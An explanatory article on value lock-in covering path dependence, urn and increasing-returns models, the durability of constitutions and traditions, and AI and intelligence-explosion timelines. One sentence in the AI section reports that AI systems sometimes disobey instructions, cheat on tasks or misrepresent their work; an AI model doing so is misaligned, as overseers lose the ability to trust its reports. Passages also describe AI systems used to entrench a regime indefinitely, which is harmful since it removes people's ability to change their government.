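# How soon values could be locked in: path dependence and the timescales of lock-in mechanisms

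## What is value lock-in, and which timescales matter?

Value lock-in is an event after which the values of powerful actors will very probably stay within a much narrower range than was possible before. Values here include moral codes, religions, political ideals and any other goals that people, institutions or machines act on. The term is used mainly in longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter a great deal morally, and in research on how advanced AI could change politics. Writers in both fields ask whether developments in the coming decades could fix the values that guide civilisation for thousands or even millions of years. Lock-in is not necessarily harmful, since the term covers permanent respect for human rights as well as permanent tyranny.

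Value lock-in builds on the older and broader idea of path dependence, which means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. The economic historian Paul David used the term in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) for sequences in which remote events, including chance ones, can strongly influence the outcome. Path dependence does not by itself make an outcome hard to undo. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI brings catastrophe gradually, distinguishes path dependence, which explains how history shapes later choices, from lock-in, the process that makes a particular choice difficult to reverse.

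### Unchangeable, or merely settled

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. For Ord, lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The short definition in the EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry is similar, requiring that nobody can alter the values any longer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which mathematically models people and AI systems learning from one another, likewise treats lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief.

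*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in by a drop in uncertainty rather than by the impossibility of change. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. Global value lock-in is the lock-in of powerful actors' values. It need not be permanent, but it has to last for millions of years or more and make a large difference to how good the long-run future is.

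They depart from Ord because "impossible to change" leaves open who would be making the change and which options that actor has. Suppose a government hands its army to AI systems built to dislike any change of regime. The systems could physically overthrow the regime tomorrow, but they never will. Whether change is "possible" in this case depends on how one describes the systems, but the chance of change is clearly tiny. The definitions also differ on outcomes that were never in doubt. If every thoughtful civilisation were bound to arrive at the same morality, that result would be impossible to change, but no event would have locked it in, because there was no uncertainty to remove.

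Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition treats a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument. The definition also requires a well-informed observer. Otherwise, publishing a good forecast would count as lock-in, because it too reduces uncertainty.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition available but prefers to avoid the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. He thinks that in the central cases, the people in power could change course but will not. Defining lock-in as a state that persists with high probability does not work well either, because whether a state qualifies then depends on how finely one describes it. A pleasant, free society that lasted thousands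 of years would count as locked in if described coarsely enough, while a world trapped in an endless cycle of booms and busts would not if described too finely. An event can also shape the long run without fixing any particular state in place. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI. Government might change greatly afterwards in either case, but the long run would still differ depending on which country had dominated.

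MacAskill therefore uses the term "persistent path dependence" for path dependence whose effects are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. He also requires that the effects predictably change how good the future is. Lock-in is then a large amount of persistent path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. MacAskill also has a practical reason for the change of term. In a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, he reports that "lock-in" confused readers of early drafts and risks making people underestimate how much they could achieve by changing the course of events.

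### How early chance can settle an outcome

The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how an outcome can become settled gradually. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The share of red swings widely at first and then hardly moves, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. It approaches some final value, and at the outset every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

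The variance of the final share (its average squared distance from the mean) measures how much remains open. Before any draw it is 1/12. Once the urn holds r red and b blue balls, the remaining variance is rb / [(r+b)²(r+b+1)]. After n draws every possible mix of colours is equally likely, and the remaining variance averages 2/(n+2) of the original. The first n draws therefore settle n/(n+2) of the original variance on average: a third after one draw, half after two, 90% after 18 and 99% after 198.

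No single draw locks in the result, which fits MacAskill's point that there is no sharp line. MacAskill also guesses that about a third of the variance in the future's value will be resolved this century, the same share that the urn's first draw resolves. But converting draws into years requires knowing how often a society makes choices of this kind. Eighteen draws take 450 years at one draw every 25 years, or a year and a half at one a month.

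The urn model leaves out two kinds of disturbance that matter a great deal in history. Conquerors can replace a society's values, which would be like emptying the urn, and a society's own members can come to dislike its values and change them, which would be like removing some of the red balls. Either would undo the result. If there were even a 1% chance at each draw that someone emptied the urn and started again with two balls, the share of red balls would never settle. The mathematics therefore shows how small early events can have large effects in an undisturbed process, but it gives no reason to think that real societies are undisturbed. A lock-in mechanism has to prevent such disturbances.

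### Increasing returns and the doubts about them

The simple urn usually ends with a mixture. For one colour to take over, drawing it has to raise its chance of being drawn again by more than it does in the simple urn. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After a red first draw, the chance of another red is 4/5 instead of 2/3, and after two reds it is 9/10. Under this rule, the colour drawn first has a 54% chance of being drawn every time after that, compared with zero in the simple urn.

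Economists call the corresponding condition increasing returns, meaning that an option benefits its users more as more people choose it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1983) illustrated it with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers take it. Once chance has put one side far enough ahead, everyone uses it, and small inducements to individual drivers will not get them to switch.

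Arthur's formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer, one preferring each technology, who arrive in random order. While the technologies are close in popularity, each buyer follows this preference, so A's lead rises and falls like a tally of coin tosses. But once the lead is large enough to outweigh the preference of buyers who favor B, everyone chooses A from then on. Suppose the initial preference is worth ten units to each buyer and every earlier purchase of a technology adds one unit to its value. A lead of eleven for either technology then locks it in, which takes 121 purchases on average. Doubling the lead required would quadruple that average. Arthur (1989) concludes in the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, that an economy can end up on a path that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary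 taxes or subsidies cannot easily change.

David had given the idea its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. In 1873 the gunmaker Remington took on the typewriter that used this layout, and at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of them. Touch typing arrived late in that decade and was designed around Remington's layout. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, although newer machines no longer had the jamming problem that had shaped it. David attributed this to three conditions: machines and skills had to match, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily unlearn what they knew. He also cited a finding from US Navy experiments that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak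 layout would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, went further and judged QWERTY and its foreign variants to be highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. If that is right, the best-known example of lock-in in economics may not have locked anyone into a bad outcome.

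The broader objection is in Liebowitz and Margolis, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), where the two economists sort path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. The early choice had lasting effects, but the path it led to is as good as any other.
- Second-degree path dependence leads to a result that people later regret, although nobody could have known better at the time.
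- Third-degree path dependence leads to a worse result that people could have avoided, or could still escape at a cost below the benefit.

Only the third degree involves a real mistake by the market, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because anyone who sees the better option can profit by moving people to it. They test this on an example of Arthur's in which option A gives its first user a payoff of 10 and option B only 4, but B improves faster. With 100 eventual users, an owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting early customers, and an owner of A only 1,450. Their account of home video also suggests that an early lead can be overcome. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS arrived in 1977 with four hours of recording time to Betamax's two and was outselling it within months.

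David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, answered that this classification is of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. The dispute only partly applies to values. In economics, lock-in means being stuck with something inferior, as Margolis and Liebowitz explain in an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, whereas value lock-in is neutral about quality. The escape from lock-in they describe also depends on someone owning the better option and being able to charge for it, and nobody owns a moral outlook in that way. There is also no agreed measure of profit and loss, since people judge new values largely by the ones they already hold, so a change that outsiders would call an improvement can look like a loss from within. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative finding to private markets and say that less is known elsewhere.

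The objection still holds in part, because a value can last a long time without trapping anyone. People may keep it on reflection, or may be able to drop it easily whenever they want to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on Arthur's result to suggest that AI systems and their users could settle early on a poor set of shared norms. This claim needs evidence about how hard the norms would be to abandon, as well as how they took hold.

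### Feasibility date, set-up time and duration

"How soon could values be locked in?" is ambiguous, as an invented case shows. The government of a small country, Norland, wants its official creed to last, and plans to hand its courts, police and schools to AI systems trained to uphold it. Suppose 2040 is the earliest that an actor with ample resources could build such systems. That year is the feasibility date, whether or not anyone builds them. Norland has less money and moves slowly. Its parliament debates the plan for three years, the purchase takes two more, and human officers keep control of the police until 2052. The set-up time is the twelve years from 2040 to 2052, including delays. The creed then stays in force until a neighbour conquers Norland in 2292, so the duration is 240 years.

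The mechanisms in the literature (AI-run institutions, concentrated power, long lives and designed minds, space settlement, and feedback between people and AI systems) can differ on all three measures. A mechanism might become available early but lock values in only briefly, or become available late and lock them in almost forever. None of the measures gives the probability that anyone will use a mechanism. Finnveden and colleagues stress that their claims concern what would be feasible, and they treat likelihood and desirability as separate questions.

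How long an arrangement lasts depends on its annual failure rate h, the probability that it ends during a given year if it was in place at the start. If h is constant, the chance of surviving T years is (1−h)^T, or about exp(−hT) when h is small. The arrangement then has about a 50% chance of lasting 0.69/h years.

| Annual failure rate | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
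| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.9% |

An even chance of lasting a million years requires an annual failure rate of about 0.0000007, or one failure in 1.4 million years. Past experience cannot establish a rate that low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below this figure would take more than four million state-years without a single failure, and 200 states observed over 5,000 years would supply only one million. Any claim about such durations therefore has to rest on an argument about how the lock-in mechanism works.

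When the failure rate is uncertain, putting its average into the formula can also greatly understate the chance of long survival. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Norland's system has a failure rate of 1% a year and a 10% chance that the rate is one in a hundred million a year. Using the average of the two rates makes survival for a million years look practically impossible. The correct probability is close to 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the system has the lower rate, and at that rate it would almost certainly last a million years.

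Even a long-lasting mechanism can't preserve values that disappear before it arrives, though. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* lists several ordinary forces that change values, including the deaths of leaders, the replacement of one generation by the next and attack by other societies. Suppose these forces give Norland a 2% chance each year of abandoning its creed. Over the 26 years from 2026 to 2052, the creed has a chance of exp(−0.52), or 59%, of surviving until the AI systems take over. If the feasibility date were 2140 instead of 2040, and set-up still took twelve years, the chance would drop to 8%. The mechanism would work just as well in 2152 and would still hold some creed in place for a long time, but probably not the creed of 2026.

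For the same reason, anything that slows change before lock-in makes present values more likely to be locked in, even if it could never preserve them permanently. Halving Norland's yearly chance of change to 1% would raise the chance that its present values are locked in from 8% to 28%, the same increase as if lock-in came in 2089 instead of 2152.

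## How long have values and regimes lasted so far?

### Constitutions, regimes and states

Written constitutions give an unusually precise record of how long political arrangements last, because most have clear dates of adoption and replacement. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced the constitutions of almost every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 it counted, 192 were still in force at the end of that period. The mean lifespan was 17 years. About 7% lasted less than two years, and about half ended within 18 years, a halfway point that *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) later put at 19 years. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The average lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 years since.

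An even chance of lasting 18 years corresponds to an annual failure rate of 3.8%. At that rate, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 50 million billion. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a rate about 55,000 times lower.

Some constitutions probably face much lower risks than others. At a constant risk of 3.8% a year, a constitution would have about 1 chance in 4,300 of reaching 217, the age of the US constitution when Elkins and colleagues wrote. Risk also changes with age. It peaks at around ten years and again at around thirty-five, and constitutions begin to stabilize only as they approach fifty. This loosely fits a pattern that MacAskill describes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as "early plasticity, later rigidity", although Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls it contentious as a claim about history. Even old constitutions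 can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974, after 165 years.

A constitution's lifespan is also a poor measure of how long the values behind it last. The Dominican Republic has written 29 constitutions since 1844, and its government stayed authoritarian through nearly all of them. Colombia went through several changes of regime under one constitution. When Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features, new ones had a correlation of 0.53 with those they replaced (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), so a good deal of the old content usually carried over. A constitution can also survive because people keep changing it. Those that were easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for those that were hard to amend.

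Regimes and states have varied at least as much. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, the Aztec empire about a century and China's Qing dynasty 268 years. These examples give a sense of scale but are not a representative sample. If states lasted as long as the Qing on average, about 0.4% of them would fail each year. That rate would have to be more than 5,000 times lower for a state to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

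### Confucianism

Traditions can long outlast states. Confucius, who lived from 551 to 479 BC, taught respect for parents and obedience to rulers when many schools of thought competed in China. The Mohists held that people should care about others as much as about themselves, while the legalists advocated harsh punishments and a strong state. In 221 BC the state of Qin, whose rulers favoured legalism, finished conquering its neighbours and began suppressing the rival schools. Its dynasty collapsed 15 years later, and Confucianism eventually took legalism's place. The video channel A Happier World, which retells the story from MacAskill's book, calls it "a great example of value lock-in".

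The Han dynasty that followed took decades to adopt Confucianism. In 136 BC, about 70 years after the Qin fell, Emperor Wu reserved official scholarly posts for experts in the Confucian classics, and in 124 BC he founded an academy to train officials in them. Later dynasties built an examination system on the same texts. Ambitious families had their sons study the classics because the state tested knowledge of them, and the men who ran the state had passed the tests themselves. Typists and offices kept each other on the QWERTY keyboard in much the same way. The government abolished the examinations in 1905, and the last dynasty ended in 1912. Confucianism survived later suppression by Mao's government and is now reviving.

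If official support for Confucianism failed once in roughly 2,000 years, its annual failure rate was about 0.05%. That is about 75 times lower than the rate for constitutions, but still about 700 times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. The rate is also too low as a guide to schools of thought in general, because people discuss Confucianism because it survived. A forecast made in 250 BC for any one school would have needed an average that also included Mohism, which died out as an organised school, and legalism, which lost its position as the ruling doctrine within a generation.

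Only part of Confucianism's content stayed the same. Han scholars joined its ethics to a theory of the cosmos in which floods and eclipses were warnings to bad rulers. Many courts then favoured Buddhism and Daoism for centuries. In the twelfth century the philosopher Zhu Xi responded to them with a new Confucian metaphysics and a different selection of core texts, and from 1313 the examinations followed his commentaries. Duties to parents and superiors lasted throughout, as did reverence for the ancient books, but the reasons people gave for those duties changed a great deal. Confucianism therefore shows that a canon and a few central norms can last for two millennia, but not that a whole system of values can.

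### Local attitudes over centuries

Economists have tried to measure the survival of values more directly by comparing places with different histories. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) studies German towns that had Jewish communities both in the Middle Ages and between the world wars. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, residents of many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while those of other towns did not. The paper uses these pogroms as a sign of medieval antisemitism and examines whether the same towns were more antisemitic nearly 600 years later.

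Towns that had a pogrom during the plague were also more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Of the 232 towns with a plague-era pogrom, 19 (8.2%) had another in the 1920s, compared with 1 of the 88 towns without one (1.1%). In 1928, the Nazi Party won an average of 4.0% of the vote in towns with a plague-era pogrom and 2.7% in the others. The difference was 1.4 percentage points after adjusting for population and for the shares of Protestants and Jews. Attacks on synagogues in 1938 were also more common in towns with a plague-era pogrom (94% against 79%). To rule out regional differences, Voigtländer and Voth compared each town with its nearest neighbours that had a different medieval record, typically about 20 miles away, and found similar gaps.

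Hatred of Jews apparently survived in some places where almost none had lived for centuries. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that parents passed it on, with help from church carvings, passion plays and local festivals. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 massacre of Jews every year until 1968. The hatred was less persistent in cities with a tradition of long-distance trade and in those that grew quickly after 1750, so trade and newcomers seem to have weakened old attitudes. A town's geographical isolation had no direct effect. However, more than nine in ten towns that had a medieval pogrom had none in the 1920s.

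Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, looked for a similar legacy over a shorter period. They combined estimates of how many people slave traders took from each African ethnic group between 1400 and 1900 with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 countries. They hypothesized that the trade had made suspicion useful. Of 144 former slaves whom a missionary interviewed in Sierra Leone in the 1840s, nearly a fifth said relatives or friends had sold them.

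People from heavily raided groups reported less trust in relatives, neighbours and local government. When a group's exposure was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) higher, trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. To separate inherited attitudes from the effects of bad local institutions, Nunn and Wantchekon used the fact that people who move keep their beliefs but leave those institutions behind. Trust depended at least twice as much on the history of a person's ethnic group as on the history of the place where that person now lived.

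Even so, the slave trade accounted for only about 1% of the variation in trust between neighbours. Nunn and Wantchekon also acknowledge that the effect may be fading. The trade lasted more than 400 years and had ended only about a century before the survey. They compare it with the division of Germany, which lasted 45 years. Another team expected the resulting differences in political attitudes to vanish within 20 to 40 years of reunification.

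### Are these legacies real?

If the twenty pogroms of the 1920s had been distributed at random among the 320 German towns, a split as lopsided as 19 to 1 would occur only about 1% of the time. But this calculation treats each town as independent evidence, and neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other in religion, wealth, politics and much else. Ten adjacent towns that share a regional culture may provide little more evidence than one town.

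The economist Morgan Kelly has raised this objection to the whole field. Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* generated pairs of maps of random noise in which nearby points had similar values, and found that standard methods often reported a strong relationship between the maps. *Understanding Persistence* (2020), also by Kelly, then adjusted 25 published results for broad geographical trends and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

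Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how large the distortion can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each two unrelated values, one "historical" and one "modern". Researchers usually take an effect seriously when the estimate, positive or negative, is more than about twice the size of its standard error. Unrelated data should pass that test about 5% of the time, but these data passed it 38% of the time. Conley and Kelly then reanalysed one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies, removing broad geographical patterns and grouping the places into a few large regions. Only two results remained significant at the 5% level.

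Both results above survived when Conley and Kelly added simple controls for geographical trends. Under their full method, the German result had a p-value of 0.07, meaning that a relationship at least that strong would appear 7% of the time if there were no real effect. The result linking the slave trade to trust had a p-value of 0.58, which is no evidence of an effect. Nunn and Wantchekon had corrected for spatial correlation using a technique that Conley devised in 1999, but Conley and Kelly find that it still produces too many false positives when the correlation is strong and extends over long distances.

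Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, disputes the earlier criticisms. He accepts that researchers in the field often misattribute effects or search through their data for significant results, but concludes that persistence is real. He thinks it is more useful to ask when it breaks down. The comparison of neighbouring towns supports him to some extent, because a trend across the whole of Germany can hardly explain a gap between towns a few miles apart. Conley and Kelly do not claim to have shown that history has no lasting effect, and an insignificant result may only mean that the data are too few, or too alike, to measure it.

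The German evidence is therefore suggestive and the African evidence weak. Even if the original estimates were right, neither would show that the past controls the present. A small local difference that survives for 600 years is path dependence, but a society with such differences can still adopt almost any values. Voigtländer and Voth point out that attitudes towards homosexuality and working women have changed radically since the 1960s.

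### Did slavery have to end?

The abolition of slavery is a harder test of how far values depend on chance. Slavery had existed for thousands of years when campaigners in London founded a society against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, and in 1981, less than two centuries after the London society was founded, Mauritania became the last country to abolish it by law.

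MacAskill argues that the history of abolition could easily have turned out differently. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) notes that many people disliked slavery but few organised against it. Those who did were a small network of Quakers and evangelical Christians. Brown argues that the American Revolution gave them their opportunity. Britons and colonists were accusing each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way for Britain to claim moral superiority. Had Britain kept its American colonies, planters from Virginia to Jamaica could also have fought abolition together, but independence divided them.

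Eric Williams gave the main economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain gave up slavery once its sugar colonies were in decline and industrial capitalism had less use for them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. The government also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's public spending, which is hard to explain if slavery had become worthless. Later history also gives little reason to think industry and forced labour are incompatible, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used both on a vast scale.

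Others think abolition would have come anyway, as societies grew richer and more people accepted the idea of equal rights. Nearly every country has abolished slavery, including countries with very different religions and governments, which supports this view. But Britain used its navy, treaties and money to push other states towards abolition, so the countries, like the towns in Kelly's problem, are not independent cases. Together they may provide little more evidence than a single case.

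The evidence that abolition could have happened at a different time is stronger than the evidence that it might never have happened. Timing alone may still matter for lock-in, because if slavery was bound to end eventually but could have lasted another century or two, a mechanism for locking in values might have arrived before then and preserved it.

### Four causes of past instability

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have failed to last, and explain how each might cease to apply:

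- Foreign intervention. Invaders destroyed Nazi Germany and the Aztec empire. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime by example: the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders.
- The ageing and death of leaders. Successors may want something else, but AI systems need not age or die.
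- New technology. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shocks would stop once there was nothing important left to invent, and might stop mattering earlier if one coalition was already far ahead of everyone else.
- Internal rebellion. Soldiers or police may turn on a regime, or rebels may defeat them. Loyal AI systems in the same jobs would prevent the first, and a large enough advantage in power would prevent the second.

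The record of constitutions supports parts of this list. In Elkins and colleagues' full statistical model, a coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end, defeat in war raised it by about half, and each new constitution in a neighbouring country raised it by 12%. A change of leader was associated with a slightly lower risk, but this result was only marginally significant. Succession may be more dangerous for personal dictatorships than for governments with settled rules.

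Finnveden and colleagues conclude that past instability is weak evidence about the future. Every state in the record faced all four threats and none could remove them, so their failures do not show how long an institution could last without those threats. The absence of a world government is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the technology to run one has not existed for long. The claim that anyone could remove the four threats needs separate evidence.

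The Qin rulers and Hitler both set out to build something permanent, and both failed within 15 years, so a regime's ambition to last is poor evidence that it will. The list of causes may also be incomplete, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. British abolition fits it badly. Slave revolts in the Caribbean added to the pressure, but no invader or revolution forced Parliament to act, and campaigners won largely by changing people's minds.

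The sceptic has a stronger argument, which is that removing some causes of failure can extend an institution's life only so far while others remain. When several independent causes can each bring down an institution, their annual rates roughly add up, so the total is always at least as high as the largest remaining rate. Suppose the four causes contribute equally to the 3.8% rate for constitutions. Removing three of them would raise the median lifespan of a constitution from 18 years to 72. An even chance of lasting a million years would require cutting the combined rate from all causes, including any that nobody has thought of, by a factor of about 55,000.

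## How soon could AI speed up research and industry?

Nobody can yet remove all the causes that have brought down past regimes and traditions. Most proposed ways of removing them depend on one or both of two developments. The first is AI that can do the work of officials, soldiers and researchers, which could also bring forward other inventions, such as treatments for ageing. The second is machines that can build more machines with little human labour, which would make robots, weapons and spacecraft far more plentiful. When the lock-in mechanisms become feasible depends largely on when these developments happen.

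### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). They have also become much better at research on AI itself. In 2023 they could complete only tasks that take human experts seconds, but by 2026 the best systems could complete tasks that take hours to days, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

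AI systems still fail at some ordinary research work. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-6, which failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in. Checking whether an AI system has described its experiments honestly is much harder than checking a mathematical proof, which a computer can do line by line.

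AI companies already rely heavily on their AI systems to build the next ones. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company was adding to its codebase in November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. These figures measure activity rather than results. Chan and colleagues cite a more informative figure, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete AI research projects that last months.

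### When forecasters expect AGI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had thought it might be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by giving a system only the knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). This is a demanding test of originality, but a system could pass it even if it were expensive and unable to do physical work.

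On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the first general AI system is November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. To count, a system must be able to physically assemble a model car as well as pass a long conversational test. The Metaculus figures that MacAskill cited in August 2025 put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

A panel of AI experts expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by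 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

Small changes in wording can shift such answers by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation instead, the date moved to 2098. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together. In a survey of 103 researchers described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought AGI was already here.

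For lock-in, it may be more useful to ask when AI could take over particular kinds of work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down, so they are closer to estimates of when an Automated Coder could be built than to predictions of when one will be.

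Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, but AI experts did too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. If Hassabis's estimate is off by a similar factor, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. But accuracy over a year or two is weak evidence of accuracy over twenty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed the forecasts of five kinds of experts and found none of them especially reliable.

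### The research feedback loop

AI could transform AI research before it can do everything else. An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. It could begin with software alone, because companies can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further.

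Each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists compare these opposing effects using a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Suppose that each doubling of all the research effort spent so far makes AI software 2^r times as efficient, and that the AI workforce grows by the same factor. Each doubling then takes twice as much work as the one before but has 2^r times as many workers, so it takes 2/2^r times as long.

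| Returns to research effort (r) | Growth of AI workforce per doubling of total effort | Time for next doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 0.87 |
| 1.9 | 3.7 times | 0.54 |

If r is below one, progress slows even though the workforce is growing. At exactly one, progress is steady, and above one it accelerates. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose results Chan and colleagues use, estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high after AI had fully automated AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. These estimates come from limited data and simplified models, and 1.2 is not far above one, where progress would stop accelerating.

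The value of r also cannot stay above one forever, because there must be some limit to how much a fixed set of computers can do. If r stayed at 1.5 and the first doubling of total effort took a year, each doubling would take 71% as long as the one before, and the formula would give infinite progress within three and a half years. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore combine estimates of r with guesses about the initial speed-up from automation and how far software can still improve. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

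Other forecasters also expect the next steps to take months or years, not days. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's model gives one year for the step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at cognitive work. This result is very sensitive to how quickly AI improves at "research taste", or judging which ideas are worth pursuing. When Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland lowered only that setting to his own estimate, the time rose to 1.75 years. Metaculus forecasters expect 28 months between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, with a range of about eight months to nearly ten years.

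The main doubt is whether AI researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. In a ten-month project, for example, researchers might spend eight months thinking and writing code and two waiting for results. If AI did the thinking and coding a hundred times faster, the project would still take just over two months, making it less than five times as fast overall. Adding more researchers would not help unless they found ways to learn more from each experiment.

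The evidence does not settle how serious this limit is. Chan and colleagues report that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments might have to grow this way because a small model may reveal little about what works in a large one. But researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this.

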